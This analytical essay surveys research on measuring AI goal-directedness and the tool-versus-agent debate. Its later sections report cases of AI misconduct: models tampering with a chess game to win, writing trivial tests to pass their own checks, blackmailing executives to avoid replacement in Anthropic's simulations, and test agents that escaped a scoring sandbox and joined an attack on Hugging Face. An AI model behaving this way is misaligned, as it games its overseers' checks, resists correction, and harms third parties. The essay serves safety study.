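Theorems about AIXI or Scientist AI start from an objective or a training method that someone has written down. No line of code in a trained network specifies what it pursues, so researchers have to infer this from its behaviour or its internal workings. Levine agrees that calculators and compilers have no goals of their own. He thinks the question of whether AI agents do needs a mathematical answer, with "goal" and "belief" defined precisely enough that both can be measured.

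Behaviour is ambiguous evidence of a system's goals. A system may fail at a task because it has a different goal or because it lacks the ability, and it may succeed while pursuing a different but related goal. The most useful experiments keep a system's abilities the same and change something else, such as its reward, its instructions or the effects of its actions.

### Changing what an action does

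*Discovering Agents* (Kenton et al., 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it won't adjust if the pipe gets wider.

In their main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 90%. Going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%, and going left finds it with probability 30%. Going left becomes the better choice if someone changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, or if the cheese is still usually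 on the right but the ice usually sends the mouse the wrong way. A mouse whose goal is the cheese will switch direction once it learns of either change.

Experimenters can also find out what the mouse wants as an end in itself. If they give it the cheese equally often wherever it ends up, a mouse that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to adjust to the ice, because its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

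An experimenter could test the two route planners by changing how drivers respond to false warnings. If drivers stopped speeding up, and the arrival-time planner learned this, it would drop the warning and show route 2. The map planner would show route 2 both before and after the change.

The result of the test depends on what counts as the system. A thermostat by itself doesn't adapt, so it isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known it would control a cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues make the same distinction for reinforcement learning. The training process adapts to the environment, but the trained policy usually can't, because it no longer changes. A language model is less clear, since it can read in its prompt that circumstances have changed and respond immediately.

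The test can reveal a problem with an objective that looks harmless. A system that recommends content might push users towards extreme views because that makes their clicks easier to predict. Everitt and other researchers had proposed scoring such a system on the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, which resembles scoring routes on a fixed map. But developers often build the user model from past clicks, which already reflect how earlier recommendations changed people. If people had reacted differently, the user model would be different, and so would the recommendations.

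Kenton and colleagues conclude that a system built this way may be influencing its users in a goal-directed way. The original proposal was probably meant for a different kind of user model, but its diagram looked the same for both kinds. A fixed map can therefore hide an objective over the world if the people who made it used data about how users respond.

Analysing one component at a time can also be misleading. In a common reinforcement learning design, a *critic* is scored on how accurately it predicts the reward for each action, and an *actor* is scored on whether it takes the action with the highest predicted reward. Someone who treated the critic as the only agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings. They could make the same mistake by analysing a predictor without the code that acts on its predictions.

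Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies agents and their objectives under certain assumptions. One is that every agent chooses optimally in every situation, including after each experimental change. Trained networks often don't, so a network that doesn't adapt may have failed to infer the consequences of the change.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They build on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that people are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps to predict what it will do. For a single choice, their measure is the average value of

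log P(choice | goal) − log P(choice | chance)

The first probability comes from a model of a system that pursues the goal with a certain level of success and otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The measure uses the level of success that best predicts the observed behaviour. The second comes from guessing at random. If there are several choices, the measure adds up the differences across them.

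In one example, a mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or right, and it goes the right way 80% of the time. The best model of a cheese-seeking mouse also goes the right way 80% of the time, so its average log probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is equally predictable from the cheese's location.

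The measure doesn't separate goals from capability. The mouse that scores 0.19 may want the cheese only a little, or it may want it a lot and have a poor sense of smell. MacDermott and colleagues also tested simulated agents that had to cross a windy grid to a goal square without falling off a cliff. They replaced between 10% and 90% of an ideal agent's choices with random ones. The agent's score fell towards zero as the share of random choices rose, even though its remaining choices aimed at the same goal.

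In another test, the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. Even agents that played perfectly scored lower, because success was easier and therefore weaker evidence that they were pursuing the goal. The score stayed high when the researchers instead searched for the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The agents headed for the nearest goal squares, so they behaved as if only those counted.

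A tool's measured goal-directedness depends heavily on what the utility function is allowed to rate. If it can rate the system's own actions in any way, every system that always gives the same response to the same input gets the maximum score, as in Shah's construction. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would not be very insightful. If the function rates only things the system can't affect, the score is always zero.

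A tester who suspects that an oracle is manipulating people should therefore measure its goal-directedness towards what happens after it answers. Another theorem makes this easier by showing that if everything that connects a system's choices to a distant event passes through a nearer one, the system must look at least as goal-directed towards the nearer event. For instance, an agent that steers next week's events must also appear to steer tomorrow's. If an oracle can affect the world only through one reader, the tester can begin by measuring its goal-directedness towards that reader's reactions.

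A high score can still be misleading. The shortest route is usually also a quick one to drive, so the map planner could look as if it were trying to get drivers there early. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues could separate true goals from such coincidences, because a true goal should still predict the behaviour after conditions change. MacDermott and colleagues' own measure requires running different policies in the system's environment, and it may take too much computation for large systems.

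### Whether anyone can measure goals objectively

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. They begin with cases where formulas for measuring it fail. In a grid with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese can do no better than one wandering at random. If a mouse wants to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes, every route is equally good.

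MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when a system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so every behaviour counts as equally goal-directed. They consider this kind of problem technical and fairly easy to fix.

A more serious objection is that a goal can be described in more or less detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or save it for later. Each description predicts the same run across the grid, and experimenters can always add details that their tests don't distinguish.

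Measurement is even harder when other agents are involved. If two mice compete for the cheese and one turns away from it, the other must decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may have to reason about how the other reasons about it, and calculating the best strategies quickly becomes impractical. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, and that a different model could give a different score.

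This is a good reason to distrust any single number for how goal-directed a system is, but it is a weaker objection to comparing particular hypotheses. Researchers can test whether an oracle's answer changes when the reader becomes easier to persuade without having a complete description of the oracle's goals. The test still depends on a particular account of what could matter to the oracle, and it won't detect anything that account leaves out.

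### What a model does and what it could do

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove capability from the measurement. They asked how fully a model uses the abilities it has when someone gives it a goal. Their formula is

GD = (actual − random) / (predicted − random)

where "actual" is the model's average performance on a whole task and "random" is the performance of random choices. "Predicted" is how well the model should do if it used all the skills it showed on the separate parts of the task. A score of 1 means that it made full use of them.

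For example, say two models have to build a tall tower, and random choices give an average height of 15 centimetres. The stronger model's skills predict a height of 18 centimetres, but it builds 17, so it scores (17 − 15)/(18 − 15) = 0.67. The weaker model's skills predict only 16.5 centimetres, and it builds 16.5, so it scores 1. The stronger model builds the taller tower but uses a smaller share of its ability.

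Everitt and colleagues used a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. In the *information gathering* task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but every reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For an 8-centimetre block, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres after one reading and 0.4 centimetres after averaging four. Repeated measurement therefore helps a model pick the two tallest blocks, though each extra reading helps less than the last.

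To predict a model's performance, the researchers first asked it only to estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always stacked the two blocks it believed to be tallest. They ran this simulation 10,000 times for each task and setting.

The other tasks used more skills:

- In *cognitive effort*, the model knew the heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as nearly equal as possible. The researchers separately tested whether it could think of the possible arrangements, work out their heights and pick the best.
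- In *plan and execute*, it also had to build the towers. Each action had a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and there was a 20% chance that a passage from Wikipedia would appear as a distraction.
- The *combined* task was the same except that the model had to measure the blocks itself.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025. For each number of blocks, they ran each model 30 times on every task and part of a task. The models were Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. The researchers also tried models that reason at length before answering, but these often made up the environment's replies, which made systematic testing difficult.

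Most of the eight models didn't make full use of their abilities. They took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably take several readings, and built a poor tower anyway.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. *GDM paper*, a discussion post about the study, puts both above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%. Everitt and colleagues say that the top two appeared to fall slightly short on the information gathering and combined tasks, but that the difference was too small to be certain.

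In these tests, high capability did not always come with high goal-directedness. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but did no better than other models when they also had to choose the arrangement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes on the same task but came close to the performance predicted from their separate skills. The models also ranked similarly across the four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model.

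Two other tests gave a roughly similar ranking. One counted how many readings a model took when estimating a single height. In the other, a tower of up to 15 blocks collapsed at a certain height, and the model could rebuild it or give up. The exceptions were the Gemini models in the tower test and Gemini 1.5 Flash in the measuring test.

The researchers also changed Gemini 2.0 Flash's instructions without changing the model. It did better on the information gathering task when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter. Even with the encouraging prompt, it performed well below the level predicted from its measured skills.

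Everitt and colleagues tested whether the Gemini models did worse on whole tasks because the conversations were longer. They led the models through the parts of a task one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to organise the whole task themselves, so length wasn't the full explanation. The researchers also read the logs to check whether the models could work out how to combine their skills. The models nearly always had the right idea, although in three of the tasks they needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

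The results provide little evidence about goals that a model might have apart from its instructions. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may also train models to keep answers short or finish quickly, which would conflict with careful measurement. A low score therefore doesn't establish that the model resembles a tool, because the model could be strongly committed to some other objective.

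*GDM paper* notes that the best models were already near the top of the scale, so these tasks can't show whether later models are more goal-directed. The post also suggests that persistence in stacking blocks has little to do with secret planning against developers, which would depend more on reasoning about means and ends.

A more recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), also warns that repeated failure may come from a lack of ability. The researchers first gave a language model standard capability tests, then had it navigate a grid to reach a goal. They varied the grid's size and the number of obstacles, and compared the model's moves with the best possible ones. The model did worse on harder grids, and irrelevant objects that looked like goals affected its behaviour. But it coped well with changes that left the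 difficulty the same, and with grids where it had to reach an intermediate goal first.

The researchers also trained *probes*, small programs meant to read information about the goal from a network's internal activity. Probes could in principle detect a goal that the agent is too weak to reach. But they don't show whether the agent uses that information to pursue the goal, since a system that only predicts other agents would also need to represent their goals.

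### Short-sighted training that rewards influence

Other experiments change what training rewards. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) studied systems whose outputs affect the inputs they receive later. A news recommender, for example, may change what its users like or which users stay. The paper calls such changes *auto-induced distributional shift*. It calls an incentive *hidden* if the system doesn't act on it but could under a different training method.

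A hypothetical recommender earns 10 points a day. On any day, it can give up 1 point to make its users more predictable, which adds 3 points the next day. With a myopic objective it never does this, because that day's score would fall from 10 to 9. Over ten days it earns 100 points. A version that made the sacrifice every day would earn 9 points on the first day and 12 on each of the other nine, or 117 in total.

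Suppose the developers train several versions with the same myopic objective and, every ten days, replace the worst with copies of the best. This outer process compares ten days of results, so it favours the version that changes its users. No version has to plan ahead for this to happen, because the process copies one that makes the sacrifice by chance.

The 2020 experiments used small artificial environments and a simulated recommender. Adding an outer learning process of this kind sometimes led supposedly myopic systems to influence their future inputs. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, had the same effect in some tests. The researchers then kept moving the learners between environments, so that a different learner got the benefit of each sacrifice. In the example above, a version that changed its users would then lose a point every day and get nothing extra in return.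 With this change, both kinds of learner passed the tests.

These environments are too simple to show how often this happens in commercial systems, but they do show that a myopic objective isn't enough without a rule like Scientist AI's ban on selecting predictors by their results in use.

### A model that writes its own tests

*MONA* compares ordinary reinforcement learning with a myopic alternative in three settings: a coding task, loan applications and a grid world. In the coding task, a language model reads a problem description, writes tests for a solution, and then writes a program that earns a reward for passing those tests. The best way to get the reward is to write tests that almost any program would pass.

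In ordinary training, the reward for the program also counts towards the earlier step of writing the tests. Suppose a passing program earns 1 point, and thorough tests lead to a passing program 60% of the time while trivial tests always do. Trivial tests then earn an average of 1 point and thorough tests 0.6, so training favours the trivial tests. Under MONA, only the overseer's approval counts for that step, so if the overseer gives thorough tests 0.8 and trivial tests 0.2, training favours the thorough tests.

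The experimental results matched this prediction. With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests, so its reward rose but its programs didn't get better at solving the original problem. MONA prevented this. Because both conditions used the same model and task, the comparison is a fairly direct test of what happens when the objective changes and ability doesn't.

The researchers chose settings in which they already knew what the undesirable strategy would look like and an overseer could judge the first step. Both conditions help MONA. The result supports changing the objective to prevent schemes that take several steps, if someone can evaluate each step.

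### Winning at chess without playing chess

In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues told language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program much stronger than any of them. The models could run commands on the computer that held the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of runs and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11%. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which didn't have the same training in extended reasoning, tried to interfere only when the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

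This is an example of *specification gaming*, in which a system meets the literal terms of its task in a way the people who set it didn't intend. An obvious objection is that the instructions asked for a win and didn't forbid interference. Bondarenko and colleagues answered that their prompts were realistic and did less to push the models towards cheating than those in earlier demonstrations.

Stockfish is far better at chess than the language models were, but it would never try to change the stored game. It searches through legal moves and scores the positions they lead to, so changing the game isn't among its options and wouldn't improve its score. Skill at chess therefore doesn't produce the behaviour. But the comparison doesn't isolate the objective, because the language models could also write commands and understand what a stored game was, and Stockfish can't do either.

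*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that specification gaming persists across a wide range of reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason substantially increased it, as did letting them reason for longer. The standard ways of discouraging it when a model is in use didn't remove it entirely.

The finding about longer reasoning suggests that capability matters, since the model's training stays the same and only the amount of reasoning changes. With more time, a model may find a loophole it would otherwise have missed. But it will use the loophole only if something in its objective, or in its reading of the instructions, makes that look better than an honest attempt. In most of the test environments, at least one model had a low rate of exploitation, which would be surprising if general ability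 made exploitation inevitable.

The effect of reinforcement learning has two possible explanations. Training may have rewarded models for exploiting loopholes in other tasks, and the habit carried over. Or it may have taught a general style of reasoning that leads to loopholes even if it never rewarded one. The researchers couldn't tell how much each contributed, because they had no access to the companies' training tasks and, for most of the models, could see only a summary of the reasoning or none at all. If the first explanation is right, developers could fix much of the problem by correcting the rewards. The second would better support the view that any effective training produces agents.

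### When a model's instructions conflict with its employer's plans

In *Agentic Misalignment*, published by Anthropic, Lynch and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models ordinary business goals in simulated companies, where the models could read and send email. They then varied the situation around each model. In some versions, the company's plans conflicted with the model's goal, or the model learned that another system was about to replace it. The model also came across information it could use to pressure the executive responsible.

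When the scenario included both a conflict and a replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 did in 80%. With neither a conflict nor a replacement, no model used blackmail. Either one alone led some models to do something harmful.

The control condition is the most informative because the models had the same capability and email access as in the other versions, so capability alone can't explain the difference in behavior. The result fits Omohundro's argument that an agent with a goal about the future has a reason to resist replacement. By that argument, a model should not resist a replacement that would pursue the same goal equally well, but some models still used blackmail when the researchers told them the replacement would do so.

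The main objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The models found the damaging information very conveniently and had few other ways to protect their goals. Lynch and colleagues accepted this, and said they had seen no such behaviour in real use. They also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test. It used blackmail in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that it was being tested. This weakens the idea that it was just playing along with an obvious test, but a model's statements about what it believes may not be reliable.

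The percentages describe models from 2025 and can't be assumed to hold for later ones. The experiment also doesn't show where the aim came from. A model trained on human writing has seen many stories in which a threatened employee or computer fights back, and it may have been continuing such a story. The emails would be equally harmful whether the model was doing that or pursuing a lasting aim of its own. To find out which, researchers would have to look for the same aim in settings that don't suggest such a story.

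## Tools and agents in use, and what they did

In his 2012 critique, Karnofsky also forecast how artificial general intelligence would work, writing that a tool ought to be "our default picture" of it. He pointed out that all the software he knew of could already run as a tool. Companies have since built very capable general systems, so we can compare his forecast with the results. The comparison shows what developers chose to build, which may differ from what they could have built.

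### Why agents might displace tools

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern gives two reasons to expect the opposite. The first is commercial. A tool has to wait for a person to read its answer and act on it, and people are slow. Gwern imagines a trading program whose human supervisor accounts for 50% of the delay in each decision. However fast the program becomes, the pair can never make decisions more than twice as fast as before.

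If the person accounts for a share *h* of the original time, and the program becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

With *h* at 0.5, making the program ten times faster speeds up the process by a factor of 1.8, and making it a thousand times faster speeds it up by just under 2. If each decision originally takes two seconds, one for the program and one for the supervisor, removing the supervisor doubles the speed. Once the program is ten times faster, a decision takes 1.1 seconds with the supervisor and 0.1 without, so removing the supervisor makes trading eleven times faster. Keeping a supervisor therefore slows trading by a larger factor as the program gets faster.

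People can also make the results worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which people play with a computer's help. Grandmasters first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later players let the program suggest moves and picked among them. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

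This argument is about who carries out the answer, and a company could remove the person without changing the objective. The map planner could still rank routes by their length on a fixed map if the company connected it to a self-driving car. But the company would then have a record of when each car arrived, and a commercial reason to score the planner on arrival times instead. Gwern thinks customers want results and regard everything else as a substitute. A traveller, for example, wants good directions only as a way to reach the destination.

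Gwern's second reason is that agents will be better at thinking, because a system learns faster if it can choose what to learn from. A program that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another photo of a dog. On simple problems, a system that chooses its own examples can need far fewer of them. To find the temperature at which a material melts to within a thousandth of the possible range, a program needs something like 1,000 tests if the temperatures are random. If it picks each temperature itself, it needs only about ten, because each test can halve the remaining range.

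The same applies to choices about computation, such as which part of a problem to work on and for how long. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in records of human games, which made it about as good as a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions missing from the records. Gwern accepts that such systems are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

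He also offers what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always decline to act, in which case it is a tool. As he notes, the proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn in which cases acting doesn't help. It also compares agents and tools only on performance.

The second argument has held up well as an account of how AI systems improve. Levine describes a shift towards systems that act. Genewein and colleagues suggest that developers who run short of good data could train on data that AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. They think it plausible that AI systems already help produce better training data for their successors.

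But most of Gwern's examples involve choices about a system's own computation. A program that requests more photos of cats chooses its requests by how they will affect its accuracy, and it can do this without having any objective about how people use its answers. The mathematics oracle wrote its own search programs and had no objective outside its virtual computer. The choice of data becomes more worrying if the most informative data come from experiments on people, or if the program can collect the data itself.

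### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could become superhuman in every area without anyone building a single general agent. He expected it to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing a bounded task. Language translation is his example of a service that could be both superintelligent and safe. A translation system may benefit from broad knowledge of the world, but its task is still to translate the text.

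The collection becomes general because developing new services is itself a service. If a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan, for example, a development service could design, train, test and deliver it. Nobody needs a system that can already do everything, as long as the existing services can produce whatever is missing. Drexler therefore regards agents as one class of product among others and denies that progress requires them.

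Drexler answers the objection that humans are slow by arguing that people can guide and monitor AI research from outside its central loop, without approving every step. In the trading example, a supervisor who sets limits each morning doesn't delay any trades. Gwern's first argument is therefore a stronger objection to Karnofsky's tool, which shows its answer to a person every time, than to Drexler's services, which rely on a bounded task for much of their safety.

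Drexler also accepts that developers will use reinforcement learning, which Gwern thought would turn tools into agents, but he replies that a system trained with rewards need not seek them. His distinction about advice, between reporting the best plan and getting a plan adopted, is much the same as the one in the bridge example. He does concede that competition might favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing, and that the AI services he proposes could make dangerous agents easier to build.

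Drexler's argument therefore depends on developers keeping tasks bounded when they have other options. *Reframing Superintelligence* calls for further study of the conditions under which a set of services would not behave like an agent. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler wrote that he assumed concerns about agents were important and did not mean to disregard them.

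### How the forecasts turned out

In 2023, chatbots had become popular but did little on their own. In the forum discussion *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* that year, one participant credited Karnofsky with partly foreseeing the boom in systems that generate text and images, but thought Gwern's prediction was ultimately proving more accurate because people were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

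Another participant compared chatbots with a story Soares told in 2017 about how hard it is to get a machine to fill a cauldron. A machine that maximises the probability of a full cauldron might flood the room to make sure it is full. The participant expected that a robot controlled by a language model would just fill the cauldron, and stop if someone asked. A third participant was less reassured, because a language model learns from text full of agents and deception and might act out what it has read without being told to. This participant thought a tool with an explicit utility function would be easier to predict in some ways.

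By October 2026, the largest AI companies were building agents. Levine writes that the first chatbots responded to a prompt and then stopped, while their successors browse the web, run code and carry out complex projects. Genewein and colleagues list recent examples, including the conversion of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Gwern and *If Anyone Builds It* both say that companies build agents because users want them and selling them makes business sense.

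People still use very capable models as tools. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (2026), Meta said its Muse Spark model, used through an ordinary chat window, had helped mathematicians write six papers that solved five open problems. The mathematicians decided what to ask and what to do with the answers.

Karnofsky's default picture therefore fitted the first popular chatbots better than it fits what companies have built since. Gwern was right that the market would move towards agents. His claim that agents would also be more intelligent is harder to test, because the same model can answer a question in a chat window and work alone for hours. Gwern summarises Drexler as expecting narrow tools to win economically, but so far the leading companies have centred their products on general models. A very capable tool may still be possible,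 but companies that find agents more profitable will build them whether or not tools would work.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics is the most promising field for capable tools, because a computer can check a formal proof, so people don't need to trust whoever wrote it. These proofs are usually written in Lean, a language in which each step must follow from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean, is probably the closest real system to the mathematics oracle that a commenter proposed to Armstrong in 2012.

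Language models have since produced proofs without such software. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer and harder tasks* describes a model that solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring 35 out of 42 points. It wrote in ordinary language, so people had to check its work, and OpenAI asked three former winners of the competition to grade it.

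In August 2026, OpenAI published ten results on harder problems. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) says that each problem had been open for at least a decade. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* explains that an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, and that people then used the same model to help prepare the manuscripts. The model also translated every argument into Lean so that a computer could check it.

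A much larger release followed on 6 October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. The 722 manuscripts form 372 families, about one family for every eleven problems. A family may contain several proofs of one result, or consequences of that result, so there are more manuscripts than solved problems.

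Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in this collection had formal proofs in Lean. OpenAI had warned that results without a formal proof might contain errors. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day after someone found a sign error in a proof, and revised fourteen others. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) adds that OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about the release, but that this did not mean the group endorsed the proofs.

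A formal proof also doesn't establish that a result is new or that it is the theorem somebody wanted, so people have to judge both. Scientific American reports that one result by Astra was less original than it first appeared, because its main step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Levine gives the example of a tool that correctly proves a weaker statement than the mathematician intended. For instance, a user might need an inequality for all positive numbers and get a valid proof that covers only whole numbers.

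Levine's imaginary tool has other faults that a checker can't detect. It passes most of its tests because they are short, standard problems, while the mathematician needs one difficult step. It also fails at the edges of a problem, such as when a denominator is zero, because its training contained few such cases. These faults make the tool less useful but don't give it a reason to deceive anyone.

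### Whether a narrow output makes a tool

The mathematics oracle's safety depended on its narrow output, its resets, its myopic score and its ignorance of the world. A language model trained on human writing knows a great deal about the world, and its developers may not have given it the other three protections.

The same methods can produce both provers and agents. The Decoder reports that OpenAI described its Olympiad model as a general reasoning system. Jerry Tworek, a researcher at the company, said the reinforcement learning system behind it had also helped train ChatGPT Agent, which acts on a user's behalf, and a model that wrote code for nearly ten hours in a programming contest. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* raises a similar worry about systems designed to know nothing of the world, since developers could perhaps apply the same methods to real-world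 data and get a general agent.

A reader can't tell from a finished proof how much agency went into finding it. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all the October results came from a single AI agent responding to a single prompt. For its earlier work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, OpenAI used a large swarm of agents, which also produced written mathematics.

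The standard developers use in training matters more than the form of the output. If a proof checker decides the reward, a persuasive but invalid argument earns nothing. If people or other models grade proofs written in ordinary language, a convincing mistake can earn as much as a correct proof, as with the agent in the sealed room. Neither kind of reward guarantees what the trained model will pursue, but the checker doesn't reward it for influencing a reader.

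A checker is also useful when nobody knows what a model pursues. Mathematicians can rely on a checked proof of the right statement even if they distrust the system that wrote it. They can use an agent's proof much as they would a tool's, provided that the system can influence only the proof. If it can also access the checker, tampering with it may be an easier way to get a high score than writing a valid proof.

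### A scored task inside a box

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents difficult cybersecurity tasks to measure their abilities. About 700 of them acted outside the test environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, sent three investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked.

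OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on attempts to look up solutions. But it also says many agents kept going after they had the right answer because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained it. They were mistaken, and their efforts did not improve their scores.

The test nominally had an objective over outputs, since an agent had to submit a correct answer. But a program in the outside world scored that answer, so an agent that pursues a high score has a reason to influence the program. The mathematics oracle avoided this problem because its score was a formula that nothing in the world could change.

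Impossible tasks make the incentive stronger. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident.

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for passing a task. On an ordinary task, honest work succeeds 60% of the time and trying to mislead the scorer succeeds 5% of the time, so honest work earns more on average. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing and trying to mislead the scorer earns 0.05 points on average. If the developers also give 0.2 points for correctly reporting that a task is impossible, the agent does best by reporting this and stopping. The agent's abilities are the same in each case. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of graders that reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

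The sealed-room theorem assumed that nothing outside the room could affect the reward before the episode ended. Here, agents could act outside the box while they still had a score to earn, so their objective gave them a reason to escape confinement, as the arrival-time planner's did.

But a desire for points doesn't explain everything the agents did. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent with a myopic objective that counted only its own score would have no reason to do this. Some of them had little to lose because their tasks were impossible, but that doesn't explain why they helped the others. Levine points out that hundreds of agents got the goal of attacking Hugging Face from another AI agent, not from a human. OpenAI suspects that the habit of communicating carried over from training in which agents were supposed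 to work together.

### What one case can show about capability

The incident supports part of the view that danger comes with capability. Weaker agents with the same aims would probably have stayed inside the test environment, and their developers might have concluded the agents were safe. OpenAI says its models are now powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to do such things if safeguards are inadequate.

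Other evidence suggests that capability wasn't enough. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model tries to compromise the systems around it. The rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI made this measurement itself, and the software may have limited what the model could do as well as what it tried to do. Some agents refused to join the attack because they considered it unethical, although Wijk and colleagues found that most agents that came across it while it was under way took part.

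An internal model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable in scale, played a smaller part. Training may explain the difference. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, that training then reinforced the cheating, and that this may have contributed to the July events. But ability could also explain the difference, because models of similar size can differ in ability and the agents most responsible used an exceptionally large amount of reasoning.

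To separate these explanations, researchers would need to give the same tasks to an equally capable model whose training had not reinforced cheating. Nobody has published such a comparison. The three outside investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and did not examine the earlier incidents in training. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

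According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a fuller investigation should let researchers run the models themselves, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples. METR would also like experiments that remove parts of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. The incident shows that capable agents can pursue a score well beyond the task they were given, but without such experiments it can't establish how often equally capable systems with other training would do so.

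### Restricting a combination of properties

A government that wants to prevent such incidents can't wait until researchers can read a model's objective. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes rules based on three other properties: *autonomy* (independence of action), *generality* (breadth of scope) and *intelligence* (competence at cognitive tasks). He would restrict systems that combine high levels of all three, and leave developers much freer to build systems that lack at least one.

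A chess program can be superhuman without being a threat, because it can only play chess. A model that answers questions on every subject can be general and highly intelligent while people decide what to do with its answers. Aguirre calls such systems Tool AI and thinks they could transform medicine and science. He also expects people to combine them into larger systems under human oversight, an arrangement that resembles Drexler's collection of services.

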